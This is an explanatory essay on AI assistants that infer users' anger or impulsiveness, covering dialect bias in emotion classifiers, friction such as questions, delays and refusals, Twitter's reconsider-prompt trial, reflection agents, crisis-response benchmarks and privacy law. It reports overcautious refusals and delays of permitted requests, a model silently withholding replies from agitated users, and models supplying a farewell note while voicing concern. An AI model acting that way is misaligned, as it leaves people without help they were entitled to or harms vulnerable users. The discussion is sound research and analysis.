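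The arrangement has changed several times since then. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that distressed users who hadn't chosen a reasoning model would now get GPT-5 Instant, because it replies faster. In December, OpenAI removed the router for people on the free and $5 plans, so their distressed messages were no longer forwarded, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI justified the change by saying the default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, now did better on safety tests. OpenAI later regretted that model's assumptions about users' emotions, so the false alarms had continued without the router. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which many of the protesters wanted to keep, from ChatGPT in February 2026, as OpenAI (2026) had announced in January. OpenAI's update of May 2026 describes notes that carry safety concerns between chats, and doesn't mention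 switching models.

### Whose words sound angry

A detector is more likely to raise a false alarm if it classifies someone's normal way of writing as angry. The best measurement of this concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles for features of the dialect. People then labelled the emotions in 875 of them, about half with many such features and half with few or none. Only African American annotators who spoke the dialect labelled the tweets with many features.

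SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English and in 60% of those in African American English. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake in only about 12% of cases overall, but its rate was 2.8 times higher for African American English, where it also missed joy four times as often. Latimer, a version of the GPT model with extra training on more diverse texts, narrowed the gap in false anger only slightly, to 2.6 times.

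Swearing explains part of the difference. In "I divorced his ass", "his ass" just means "him", but the models' labels were more strongly associated with this kind of profanity than the African American annotators' labels were. Those annotators reported more emotion than the other annotators in almost every category, so they weren't simply slow to see anger.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Only three annotators spoke the dialect, a single person labelled about a quarter of the tweets in that dialect, and nobody checked the labels with the people who wrote the tweets. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it as low as 0.05, which probably inflates the model's errors in both dialects. But a difference this large, in the same direction for all four of the better models, is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

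An assistant that used these labels as evidence of impulsiveness would make things worse. Suppose that 40% of impulsive requests and 20% of considered ones really are angry, whoever writes them, and that the detector catches all of this anger but also makes SpanEmo's errors:

| Dialect | Impulsive requests labelled angry | Considered requests labelled angry | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General American English | 55% | 40% | 1.4 |
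| African American English | 76% | 68% | 1.1 |

For speakers of African American English, the label would be almost useless as evidence, yet far more of their considered requests would get it. Comparing each message with the user's usual writing would remove some of this error, though not for new users.

The available work suggests that models may misread autistic users' feelings, but it doesn't measure how often. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that researchers have described surprisingly little about how autistic people write, since most studies of autistic language concern children and speech. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), people did better than language models on 18 questions about autism myths, and the models had particular trouble with the social and emotional ones. If a model has learned the myth that autistic people feel less than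 others, it could easily misread a plain, literal message as cold, and it might also treat an unusually direct one as hostile.

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes models that assume autistic people should adapt to "typical" ways of communicating, and suggests letting users set their preferred style. This would be an easy improvement for many other people too, including the nurse, who could tell the assistant once that she writes bluntly.

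People writing in a second language may have a similar problem. Jean-Marc Dewaele's surveys of multilingual speakers found that swear words usually feel strongest in a person's first language, so someone may choose an English word that sounds harsher to others than it feels to them. They may also leave out softening phrases they haven't learned. Cultural norms can mislead a detector even when the grammar is standard. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which can be friendly banter among African Americans but sound like an insult to white readers. The error rates for any of these groups may differ from SpanEmo's or GPT-4o-mini's, so builders have to measure them on the system they will deploy.

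### Should an assistant question an adult's impulse?

Even if the detector is right that the user at 1:40 is acting on impulse, people disagree about whether the assistant should do anything about it.

One view is that adults are entitled to act on impulse. They propose marriage, resign and end friendships without first having to prove that they are calm. Altman stated a version of this principle in September 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI should "treat our adult users like adults". His example was flirtatious conversation, which is an easier case than a message that will hurt somebody else.

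The opposing view is that ignoring obvious agitation fails the person. If you handed a friend your phone in a rage and told them to send a message, a good friend would ask whether you were sure. The assistant also plays a part, because sending the message for you removes steps that might have given you time to cool off. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that if a bridge is merely risky, others should warn a man and then let him cross, but even he makes an exception for someone in a "state of excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

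Defenders of impulse can reply that an assistant knows less about you than a friend does. A friend has heard about your last ten years, and you can tell them to mind their own business. The assistant may have only 19 words to go on, and its maker applies the same policy to millions of strangers. Agitation is also seldom obvious in text, and readers' estimates of it barely match writers' own. Mill's exception, if applied using a poor detector, would permit interference with anyone who sounds excited, and detectors classify some dialects as excited more often than others.

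The best answer to this is that sending the message is also a decision made under uncertainty, and it can't be undone. Poor evidence is a reason to interfere lightly rather than not at all. A question such as "Send it now, or in the morning?" leaves the decision with the nurse, who can answer in one word.

I find that persuasive... 

This argument holds only for a question that the user can see and dismiss. It is much weaker for a refusal, and weaker still for a hidden change of model, because users can't object to an intervention they don't know about. Deaths like Sophie Rottenberg's don't settle the matter either. The case for stepping in when someone may die doesn't depend on how long they have thought about it, and it doesn't apply to a message that ends a friendship.

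### Auditing for harm

After measuring a detector's accuracy, a builder still has to find out how it affects people. The audit should start by counting false alarms and misses for each group, using users' own labels as the reference. Labels from outside annotators could hide these errors, because the models that Dorn and colleagues tested mostly agreed more closely with annotators who didn't speak the dialect of the text than with those who did.

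Users should volunteer which groups they belong to, because guessing can itself do harm. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* recounts that Jaiswal and Washington trained a model to identify autistic people from their tweets, then published their ethical concerns and deleted the model and the data. Finding a large gap between groups doesn't take many volunteers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 15% and 30%, the builder needs about 120 considered requests from each group. The same chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 20% requires about 900 from each.

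If a group is too small for that, its members can rewrite a set of standard requests in their own words, keeping the meaning the same. The builder can then check whether the flag changes. This test shows whether wording alone can cause a false alarm, but not how often real users encounter one.

Users also need a way to appeal, so the system has to tell them when it has acted on a flag. Appealing should take one tap, and the system mustn't count an angry appeal as further evidence of agitation. The builder should record how many appeals succeed in each group, but a low number of appeals doesn't prove there were few errors, because people who expect to be disbelieved may not appeal.

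The follow-up survey should include both flagged and unflagged users. Besides regret, it should ask whether they gave up, used another app, or felt that the assistant had talked down to them. For a random share of flagged requests, the assistant should carry on as normal, so that the builder can see what the intervention changed. The builder needs this comparison to find out whether people learn to hide their feelings, because someone who has just sent their angriest message of the month will probably write more calmly next time whatever the assistant does.

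To check whether correct readings make answers worse, the builder can use Ibrahim and colleagues' method of asking the assistant the same factual questions with and without a sentence about the user's mood, then comparing the error rates. The test should include questions where the user is sad and wrong, since a kind assistant is most likely to agree with the user's mistake in those cases.

Finally, the audit should check whether a label carries over into later chats. OpenAI reports that its temporary safety notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. That average could hide some bad notes, since it would be about the same if one note in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5.

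A builder can test whether a false label affects later requests by labelling a test account "impulsive" and using it the next day for an ordinary request, such as booking a train. An identical account without the label should make the same request and get the same treatment. The builder should repeat the test after the label is due to expire, and again after deleting the chat that produced it. An extra "Are you sure?" on only the labelled account would show that the label was still in use.

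## Choosing a response when the estimate is uncertain

After testing and auditing a detector, a builder has to decide how the assistant should respond to a flag. Suppose the detector flags the message about the friendship, and the flag has a 22% chance of being right, which was the imaginary detector's precision when 5% of requests were impulsive. The assistant can't tell the nurse from the user who has just quarrelled, so it needs a response that works for both.

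### Six responses, from lightest to heaviest

| Response | What the assistant does at 1:40 | What it costs the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Sends the message | Nothing |
| Reversible draft | Writes the message and leaves it ready to send | One tap |
| One question | Asks, "Send it now, or in the morning?" | A one-word answer |
| Pause prompt | Shows her the message again, with buttons to send, edit or cancel | Rereading it and pressing a button |
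| Delay | Holds the message for a day | A day's wait, or sending it some other way |
| Refuse | Declines to send it | Sending it herself, after software has overruled her |

A draft takes little extra effort, and it restores some of the steps that disappear when an agent sends messages itself. It probably won't stop a user who is still furious, since they can press "send" straight away. Delaying the message by a few seconds so the user can cancel it, as Gmail's Undo Send does, has the same weakness.

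The assistant can learn something new by asking a question, whereas a prompt to pause only gives the user another look at their own words. That may be enough if the user typed them in a rage.

The order of the heaviest responses is debatable. If the nurse has another messaging app on her phone, an immediate refusal may inconvenience her less than a day's delay would, especially if the assistant doesn't tell her it is holding the message. But by refusing, the assistant passes judgment on her decision, and she may mind that more than the wait.

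### When friction is worth imposing

Friction helps only when a request is impulsive and the friction changes what the person does, but it costs something to everyone it stops. It is therefore worth imposing when:

p × r × H > c

Here *p* is the chance that the request is impulsive, *r* is the share of impulsive requests that the friction changes, *H* is the harm avoided by each change, and *c* is the burden on each person stopped.

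As a hypothetical example, suppose that sending a message the user will regret does 100 units of harm, asking the user a question does 2, and delaying the message by a day does 30. Suppose too that users change half of their impulsive requests after a question and 90% after a delay.

With *p* at 0.22, the question passes easily because its expected benefit is 0.22 × 0.5 × 100 = 11 and its burden is 2. The delay fails because its expected benefit is 0.22 × 0.9 × 100 = 19.8 and its burden is 30. For every 100 flags, the delay would prevent about 20 regretted messages, compared with 11 for the question, but it would make 78 people with considered requests wait a day.

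The answer changes with the estimate:

| What the assistant knows | p | Benefit of a question (cost 2) | Benefit of a day's delay (cost 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked in April how to end a friendship kindly | 3% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Only that the message is angry, blunt and late | 14% | 7 | 12.6 |
| Only that the detector flagged it | 22% | 11 | 19.8 |
| The detector flagged it, and the user says they haven't been thinking about it for a while | 74% | 37 | 66.6 |

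If the assistant has a record of the nurse's question in April, it should send her message. A delay passes the test when *p* is above 33%, but asking a question does more good on balance until *p* reaches 70%. This favours asking first and offering to hold the message only if the answer suggests that the user is acting on impulse.

The harm depends on what the user has asked for. If they want to order a sofa that the shop will take back, *H* might be only 5. The benefit of asking a question is then 0.55, so the assistant should place the order. For the message, *H* should include the harm to the friend as well as the user's regret.

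The rule also adds up burdens without considering who bears them. Fifty questions spread over fifty people are a minor nuisance, but fifty questions to one blunt night nurse would drive her away. A builder should raise *c* each time the assistant interrupts the same person, or cap the number of interruptions. The rule also assumes that it is sometimes acceptable for an assistant to interfere with an adult's impulse, which some people reject.

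*r* is the hardest number to guess. In the example, the question is worth asking if it changes more than about 9% of impulsive requests, so the builder doesn't need a precise figure but does need some evidence that friction changes what people do.

### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the largest test of a pause prompt, a randomised trial with 219,052 Twitter users that ran for six weeks from 26 February 2021. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. They designed the prompt to interrupt people in a "hot state", which is very close to the problem of the message at 1:40.

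A classifier scored English-language replies on Twitter for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. The first time someone wrote a reply that scored above a set threshold, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two groups. In one group, Twitter posted such replies as usual. In the other, when the user clicked "Reply", Twitter showed them the text again and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could post it unchanged, edit it or delete it. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

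The classifier that triggered the prompt was excellent by the usual standards. Before the trial, five annotators judged each of 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt. In 95% of cases, a majority called the reply toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

Yet users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 revisions, only 37 made the reply less offensive. Another 23 changed nothing of substance, 18 disguised a swear word with asterisks or similar, and 3 made the reply worse. So users made about 8% of all prompted replies milder, or about 17% were improved if we include cancellations.

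The prompt reduced offensive replies by 6.4%, to an average of 5.80 per person in the prompted group compared with 6.20 in the other group. Both groups posted about the same number of replies in total, so the prompt didn't simply drive people away. The prompted group also wrote fewer offensive replies later on, and 12.9% fewer of its members wrote at least five replies that qualified for a prompt. Other users were also slightly less likely to answer them offensively.

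The prompt became less effective with repetition. People cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it, but each further prompt made them more likely to post the reply unchanged. This was true of people who wrote one or two offensive replies and of those who wrote many. The researchers suggest changing the prompt's wording or design from time to time. The declining effect is also another reason for an assistant to interrupt rarely.

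Katsaros and colleagues had also predicted that prompted users would delete fewer tweets afterwards, because they would post fewer things in haste. But deletions didn't fall. Users in the two groups deleted an average of 17.96 and 18.02 tweets. This is weak evidence that the prompt didn't prevent regret, because the trial was unlikely to detect such an effect. The deletion counts include tweets of every kind, and the average person in the prompted group wrote only about two replies that qualified for a prompt. If the prompt improved 17% of these, it improved about 0.3 replies per person. Even if users would otherwise have deleted all of those replies, the drop would have been smaller than the comparison's standard error of 0.41.

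### Heated text and regretted text

The classifier could be right 95% of the time while most people posted their replies anyway, because people may stand by replies that readers find toxic. People are often rude on purpose. They may be defending themselves or think the other person deserves it. Katsaros and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged online harassment to be more deserved when its target had done something wrong. The nurse presumably thinks something similar about her friend.

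A builder who treated toxicity as a sign of impulsiveness would therefore report 95% precision for a system whose users changed their reply, even trivially, only 31% of the time. The 31% doesn't measure impulsiveness either, because someone who is still furious may post the reply and regret it the next morning, and someone who cancels may just be worried about losing their account. The researchers didn't ask users for their reasons, or what they thought of their replies a week later.

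The trial gives some support to asking a question about the 1:40 message. With the numbers used above, a question is worth asking if it prevents 2 regretted messages for every 100 people it stops. Twitter's prompt improved 17 replies in every 100. If a question had a similar effect, and one in eight of those changes spared somebody a real regret, it would just meet that threshold. But a reply to a stranger on Twitter is very different from a message to a friend of ten years, and people may be much more or much less willing to reconsider the message to the friend.

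### Waiting without a reason

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a short delay would give people time to think without the awkwardness of a question. In the study, 240 people used a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or improving an email to a friend, and had to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each reply to begin.

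The length of the wait did not significantly affect how many prompts people wrote or how often they edited them. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 63 wrote that it made little or no difference, and only 5 described using the time productively, for example to plan their next prompt, though others may have done so without mentioning it. But 43 took the wait as a sign that the AI was thinking, and people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated its answers as more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds did.

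The participants were calm and doing routine work, and the delay lasted only 20 seconds, so the result doesn't rule out that waiting overnight would help. But it suggests that an unexplained pause of a few seconds is poor friction. The user who has just quarrelled would probably just wait, and might think the assistant had considered the message carefully and approved.

### Agents that help people reflect

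Some researchers have gone beyond a single question and built agents that help people think through a decision. A group mostly at TU Delft in the Netherlands has published three studies of such agents, all with people considering major choices such as whether to have children or move abroad.

Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how people reflect without help. *Reflection Before Action* introduced PROBE, a scheme for coding what someone writes before a decision. It sorts each thought into one of seven categories, such as feelings, beliefs, past experience, likely difficulties and other people's perspectives, and records whether the person elaborated on it. Forty people wrote to a chatbot about a decision, and the chatbot did little more than encourage them to add detail. On average, the participants used 3.2 of the seven categories, and nobody used all seven.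 About 80% elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts.

The participants thought more highly of their reflections than the coders did, rating them about 3.9 out of 5 for breadth and 4.0 for depth, and few mentioned any limitation. Even so, 80% wanted an agent to help, mostly to point out what they had missed. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the coders saw only what people typed in one short session. After months of thinking about everything else, the nurse might write two sentences about her feelings, which would score as narrow and shallow under PROBE.

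The second study tested an agent that tries to fill such gaps. In *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026), the agent sorts a user's thoughts into internal ones (feelings and values), external ones (practical constraints and other people's opinions) and experiential ones (what has happened to them or to people they know). It gives each category a score:

coverage = number of thoughts + number of elaborations on them

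Suppose someone deciding whether to leave a partner writes four thoughts about their feelings and elaborates on two of them, which gives a score of 6. They write one thought about money, for a score of 1, and nothing about past experience. The agent may then ask what they have learned from earlier relationships. At other times, it asks them to say more about a thought they haven't elaborated on.

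The researchers randomly assigned 128 people to Reflecti-Mate or to a simpler agent. Both used the same language model and had the same goals, but the simpler agent kept no scores. Of those who used Reflecti-Mate, 72% agreed that its questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% for the simpler agent. The share who felt the questions had helped them elaborate did not differ significantly (72% and 79%).

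The simpler agent also pushed everyone towards using more words associated with reasoning, such as insight and causal words, whether they had started out writing mainly about emotions or drawing on intuition. A detector that counts such words as signs of deliberation would therefore give misleading results. If an assistant questions a user and then scores their answers, the score will partly reflect the effect of its own questions.

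Neither agent gave advice, and ten people complained about this or said they had expected some. The study also didn't follow up on anyone's decision, so it can't show that Reflecti-Mate led to better choices or fewer regrets. Participants had to complete at least ten exchanges with the agent, which may suit someone who has sat down to think about a divorce, but the nurse has only a ten-minute break. Agents like this make sense for people who want help deciding, but would greatly slow down someone who has asked for a message to be sent.

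### The same pattern for different reasons

Reflecti-Mate assumes that a user who writes mostly about one kind of consideration has neglected the others. The group's third study, *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, August 2026), checked this by asking the users. Whenever the agent would normally have changed the subject, it instead described the pattern it had found, such as the user writing far more about feelings than about practical matters. It then asked whether the user recognised the pattern, why they thought it had arisen and what they wanted to discuss next, without revealing which subject it would have chosen.

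This happened 232 times with 62 people. They recognised the pattern 89% of the time, so the agent usually described their behaviour correctly. But they gave nine kinds of reason for it:

| Reason for the pattern | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| They had deliberately focused on what mattered most | 27.6% |
| They saw a personal tendency at work, such as rationalising feelings | 19.8% |
| An emotion, such as guilt, was driving it | 13.8% |
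| The decision itself called for it | 11.2% |
| They always think that way | 8.6% |
| They didn't know | 6.9% |
| The conversation had led them there | 6.5% |
| They disputed the pattern | 3.9% |
| They talked about the decision without explaining the pattern | 1.7% |

In 19 of these cases, the agent had found almost the same pattern, with feelings and values leading everything else by a similar margin. The agent would have treated these cases alike, even though they included eight of the nine kinds of reason.

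Users chose the direction the agent would have taken only 45.3% of the time, but they were often still willing to broaden their thinking. When they continued the conversation, 74.4% of their choices were to discuss something other than the subject they had dwelt on most. Telling users about the pattern may have encouraged this, but the study had no comparison group that wasn't told.

The exact shares are uncertain because one researcher sorted the answers, and four language models that repeated the work agreed with her only moderately (kappas of 0.42 to 0.50). Tarvirdians and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasons may be rationalisations, since people often don't know why they do things. But the main finding doesn't depend on the exact shares. Answers describing a deliberate focus were twice as common as answers blaming an emotion, so an agent that assumed a one-sided conversation meant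 the user was carried away by emotion would often have been wrong.

### Asking compared with inferring

Asking has clear advantages over inferring. Only the nurse knows that she has spent months thinking, and a question lets her correct a wrong guess before the assistant acts on it.

However, an angry user's answer may be as poorly considered as their request. The anger that makes someone want to send a message can also make them certain that they have thought it through. PROBE's participants were confident in fairly shallow reflections, even though they had no reason to be angry. None of the three studies tested people who were furious and wanted something done at once, so we don't know how reliable their answers would be.

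Anger could make a user's answer much less informative. In the earlier example, half of the people acting on impulse answered "no" when asked whether they had been thinking about it for a while. A "no" raised the chance that a flagged user was acting on impulse from 22% to 74%, and a "yes" lowered it to 13%. If anger makes people so sure of themselves that only 15% of those acting on impulse say "no", then a "no" raises the chance to only 46%, and a "yes" lowers it to only 20%. The assistant will hear "yes" most often, and it learns almost nothing from that answer.

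It might be better to ask about facts than about the user's state of mind. Even someone in a rage can easily give an accurate answer to "Did something happen tonight?" The nurse can reply, "No, I'm just on my break," while the other user will probably describe the quarrel. But some people will find the question intrusive, and a quarrel can be a good reason to end a friendship. Nobody seems to have tested whether the answers predict regret.

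Asking "Send it now, or in the morning?" reminds the user that they can wait and lets them choose, without requiring any self-knowledge. But a furious user will choose "now", so the question will mostly help people who already have some doubt.

The assistant can also avoid this problem by asking users what they want before they are upset. Someone who knows their own habits could tell the assistant to hold any angry message to a friend until morning, and could decide how hard it should be to override that instruction. A delay is far less objectionable when the user has chosen it, so *c* in the rule is lower.

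Some people already ask for this kind of check. The two heavy users who took their impulse purchases to a language model told Kim and colleagues that they had just wanted to hear the words from someone. One hoped to be stopped, while the other, a student, wanted approval. The student also said that he sometimes asks models to ask him questions that make him think more deeply. So the same person may want approval on one occasion and a challenge on another. An assistant could ask such a user, "Do you want me to argue against this?"

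### When the assistant notices and still responds badly

Even a correct estimate is useful only if the assistant then responds well. The clearest evidence that estimating and responding are separate skills comes from conversations about suicide and self-harm. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026), an article in TIME, reports on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help.

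*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in 25 models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should do. Three language models checked each reply against the list, and their verdicts agreed well with clinicians' on a sample.

The typical model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, but only 70.3% of those for pointing the user to help and 46.0% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step towards help, such as naming a suitable crisis service.

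That figure sounds worse than it is. The models offered some route to human help in 94.5% of the 200 conversations that the researchers examined closely, though often a generic or incomplete one. The conversations were also simulations with fixed scripts, longer replies tended to score higher, and the scores were only weakly related to clinicians' overall opinion of a reply. Leaving a step out may sometimes have been defensible. When Rein and colleagues showed the models a reply that included the missing step, the models usually preferred their own, and in more than a third of cases involving routes to help they produced arguments that the omission was right. The researchers don't claim to know whether it was.

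A safeguard can fail by reacting to the wrong signal. One model returned no reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those where the user was planning suicide. It would have left many agitated users without support while continuing to talk to those in greater danger, even though refusing to reply may look cautious.

A model can also express concern and still help with a harmful request. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes tests by Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models were much less likely than older ones to encourage suicide outright. But some urged the user to seek support and, in the same reply, supplied what the user had asked for, such as a farewell note.

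The equivalent at 1:40 would be an assistant that writes, "You sound really hurt, and I'm sorry," and then sends the message. It would have read the user correctly and would get full marks on a test of emotion recognition. But sympathy alone gives the user no chance to reconsider, so its *r* in the friction rule is close to zero. A builder should therefore score what the assistant does with the message separately from what it says about the user's feelings.

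## Privacy: what the inference collects and what the law allows

An assistant can only tell the nurse from the user who has just had an argument by inferring things that neither chose to disclose. As it gets better at this, its developer could learn more about both of them, even if the assistant always responds well.

### Facts that nobody typed

The message sent at 1:40 a.m. contains one plainly personal fact, that a ten-year friendship is ending. Together with a few months of the nurse's other chats, it could support guesses that she works nights, sleeps badly and may be depressed. She typed none of this, and she had no chance to withhold it because she doesn't know which details the system will combine. Some of the guesses may concern her friend, who has no account and hasn't agreed to anything.

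A wrong guess can harm the nurse as much as a right one. If she is depressed and her employer finds out, she has lost control of a secret. If the software wrongly records her as depressed, she has to disprove something she never said, perhaps to people who trust the software more than they trust her. A lawyer in a custody dispute could use the record in either case.

False labels also accumulate if the system keeps them. The imaginary detector wrongly flags 15% of considered requests. Suppose someone makes 20 requests in a month, all of them considered. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system flags at least one is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. Real errors would cluster among blunt writers, so fewer people would get a false label, but some would get many. After a false alarm, the user may only have to answer one extra question if the system discards the reading, but storing readings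 will soon give many people who never acted on impulse a record of doing so.

### Readings and records

Some inference is unavoidable, because a language model can't respond sensibly to an angry message without processing the anger in it, even if no one has built a separate emotion detector. That inference is gone once the reply is finished, unless the developer saves it. Other people can read a stored profile, steal it, demand it in court or find a new use for it.

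Deleting an inferred mood but keeping the chat protects the user less than it seems to, because anyone who has the chat can run a detector over it later, possibly a better one. A promise not to store moods therefore protects users much more if the company also deletes conversations. But if the company keeps the mood label and deletes only the chat, the user can no longer point to what they wrote to dispute the label.

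The trade-off is sharpest for personal history, which may be the most useful signal but requires keeping data the longest. Suppose the nurse sends her message in August, and the system deletes chats after 90 days. Her April question about ending a friendship kindly is gone, so the estimated probability that she is acting on impulse stays at 14% instead of falling to about 3%, and the assistant asks, "Send it now, or in the morning?"

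So after deletion, she only has to give a one-word answer. Many people would accept that if it meant the company deleted months of private conversation. Deletion is worse for someone who keeps ending the same friendship and making up, because an assistant with no record of the reconciliations can't remind them.

Storing a short summary instead of whole conversations protects privacy less than one might hope, because the summary can still contain the most sensitive details. "Asked in April how to end a ten-year friendship" may be what the nurse would least like a stranger to read.

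### How people regard emotion inference

People who learn about emotion inference tend to dislike it. Andalibi and Buss (2020) interviewed 13 adult social media users in the US for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*. The participants regarded emotions as intimate and open to manipulation, and many found the technology invasive or frightening. Andalibi and Buss argue that companies should treat data about emotions as sensitive.

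People can object to emotion inference even when it is meant to help them. In *Data Subjects’ Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions*, Roemmich and Andalibi (2021) asked people about systems that infer someone's emotions and then offer support, which is close to what an assistant does when it suggests waiting until morning. Attitudes were mostly negative, partly because people doubted that software could care about them.

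Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, found that even correct inferences made people uncomfortable and seemed to threaten their control over their own lives. Making a detector more accurate in response to privacy complaints may therefore make the complaints worse.

All three papers rely on small sets of interviews about social media, where people mostly write for each other. Someone who writes to an assistant at least expects it to process their words. But Technology and Society reports wider dislike in a UK-wide survey from 2020, in which 66% of people completely rejected the use of data about emotions in political advertising, and 58% rejected emotion tracking at work through emails, cameras and voice.

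Chatbot users may share a great deal anyway. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 chatbot users in the US between June and August 2025. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, even though almost all regarded the empathy as simulated. Some had told a chatbot about grief or trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy, and a few assumed that the developers of an empathetic chatbot would guard their data more carefully.

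In an earlier study, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) also interviewed 21 people in the US, this time about using general-purpose chatbots for mental health. Some made a more serious mistake, believing that the confidentiality rules that bind therapists also protected their chats.

The newer interviews can't show how common this behaviour is, or that empathy caused it, because Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already found a chatbot empathetic. All 21 had also used one for therapy or companionship. But the researchers cite experiments in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. If warmth does have this effect, an assistant that detects sadness and responds kindly will collect more personal information to use in its next inference.

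People can disclose things impulsively. One of the 21 participants preferred typing to talking because it's easy to get caught up in a spoken conversation, and said, "I think impulsivity is the main issue: people accidentally divulge too much." The user who has just quarrelled with a friend may regret what they told the assistant about her as much as the message they sent her. The disclosure is easier to undo than the message, because the assistant can offer the next day to delete the conversation.

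The participants mostly wanted control over their conversations. About half wanted to know who could see them. Some wanted passwords on sensitive chats, and a few wanted automatic deletion. One wanted an independent body to confirm that deleted chats were gone, which is sensible because users can't check this themselves. A few didn't want sensitive subjects to resurface in unrelated conversations. One man had asked a chatbot how to cope with his father's death, and didn't want the same sympathy later when he only needed a quick answer.

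### Crisis Text Line and Loris

The best-known example of a company reusing emotional conversations involves Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit whose counsellors exchange text messages with people in distress, some of them suicidal. It shared data from these conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had helped to create. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand sentiment in chats. The arrangement became widely known in January 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it within days.

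In its defence, Crisis Text Line said that it had removed identifying details and handled the data securely. Trujillo (2025), writing for the organisation, adds that it was open about its aims in working with Loris, which were to spread its methods for calming conversations and possibly to earn money for its charitable work. She says that it made no financial gain in the end and that it required Loris to return or delete the data. The researcher danah boyd, a founding board member, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that the sharing had already stopped when the organisation changed its leadership. She also wrote that the board had concluded that sharing the data was wrong.

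Removing names reduces the risk of exposure, although Silicon Republic cites research that traced supposedly anonymous records back to individuals. Removing names also doesn't address the objection that a company was building a commercial product from words people had written to get help. Deleting the transcripts doesn't necessarily undo what a model has learned from them.

Texters had received a privacy document that described data sharing, but Silicon Republic also reports that critics doubted people understood what they were agreeing to. Someone in crisis is poorly placed to make a considered decision about a consent form. An assistant that asked the furious user at 1:40 for permission to analyse their emotions would have the same problem.

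### Moods and advertising

An estimate that someone is acting on impulse is valuable to sellers. A company that uses this estimate to decide when to suggest waiting until morning could also use it, without extra data or a new model, to decide when to show a discount that ends in ten minutes.

Worry about companies inferring users' emotions predates chatbots. In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could identify when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it didn't offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state.

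AI companies have since taken different positions on advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to personalise ads in most countries from that December, but said it wouldn't use topics such as health, religion or political views to do so. When OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, never to sell them users' data, and to keep ads away from sensitive topics such as mental health. The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude would remain free of ads.

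The limits Meta and OpenAI have set out apply to topics, but people can reveal their moods when writing about any topic. A rule that keeps ads out of conversations about mental health doesn't stop a company from noticing that someone shopping for a sofa sounds lonely. To cover this, the companies would have to name inferred emotions and impulsiveness separately and commit to not using them for advertising, regardless of what the user is discussing.

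### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly don't apply to an assistant that reads text, because the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data means data obtained by technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice.

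The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices say, for example, that inferring emotions from written text doesn't use biometric data, but inferring them from keystrokes (how someone types) does. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat these examples and add that the Act doesn't specifically classify language-based AI companions as high-risk. The text example concerns the tone of "a certain article", which isn't quite the same as judging the mood of someone who wrote a message. However, the 2025 guidelines put all emotion inference without biometric data outside the ban, so an assistant that reads only words should be outside it too.

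A builder who adds typing rhythm to the detector will therefore come under much stricter rules:

- Since February 2025, the Act has banned such systems in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly and doesn't accept general monitoring of stress as one of them.
- Since 2 August 2026, the date given in the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), anyone deploying such a system elsewhere has had to inform the people exposed to it.
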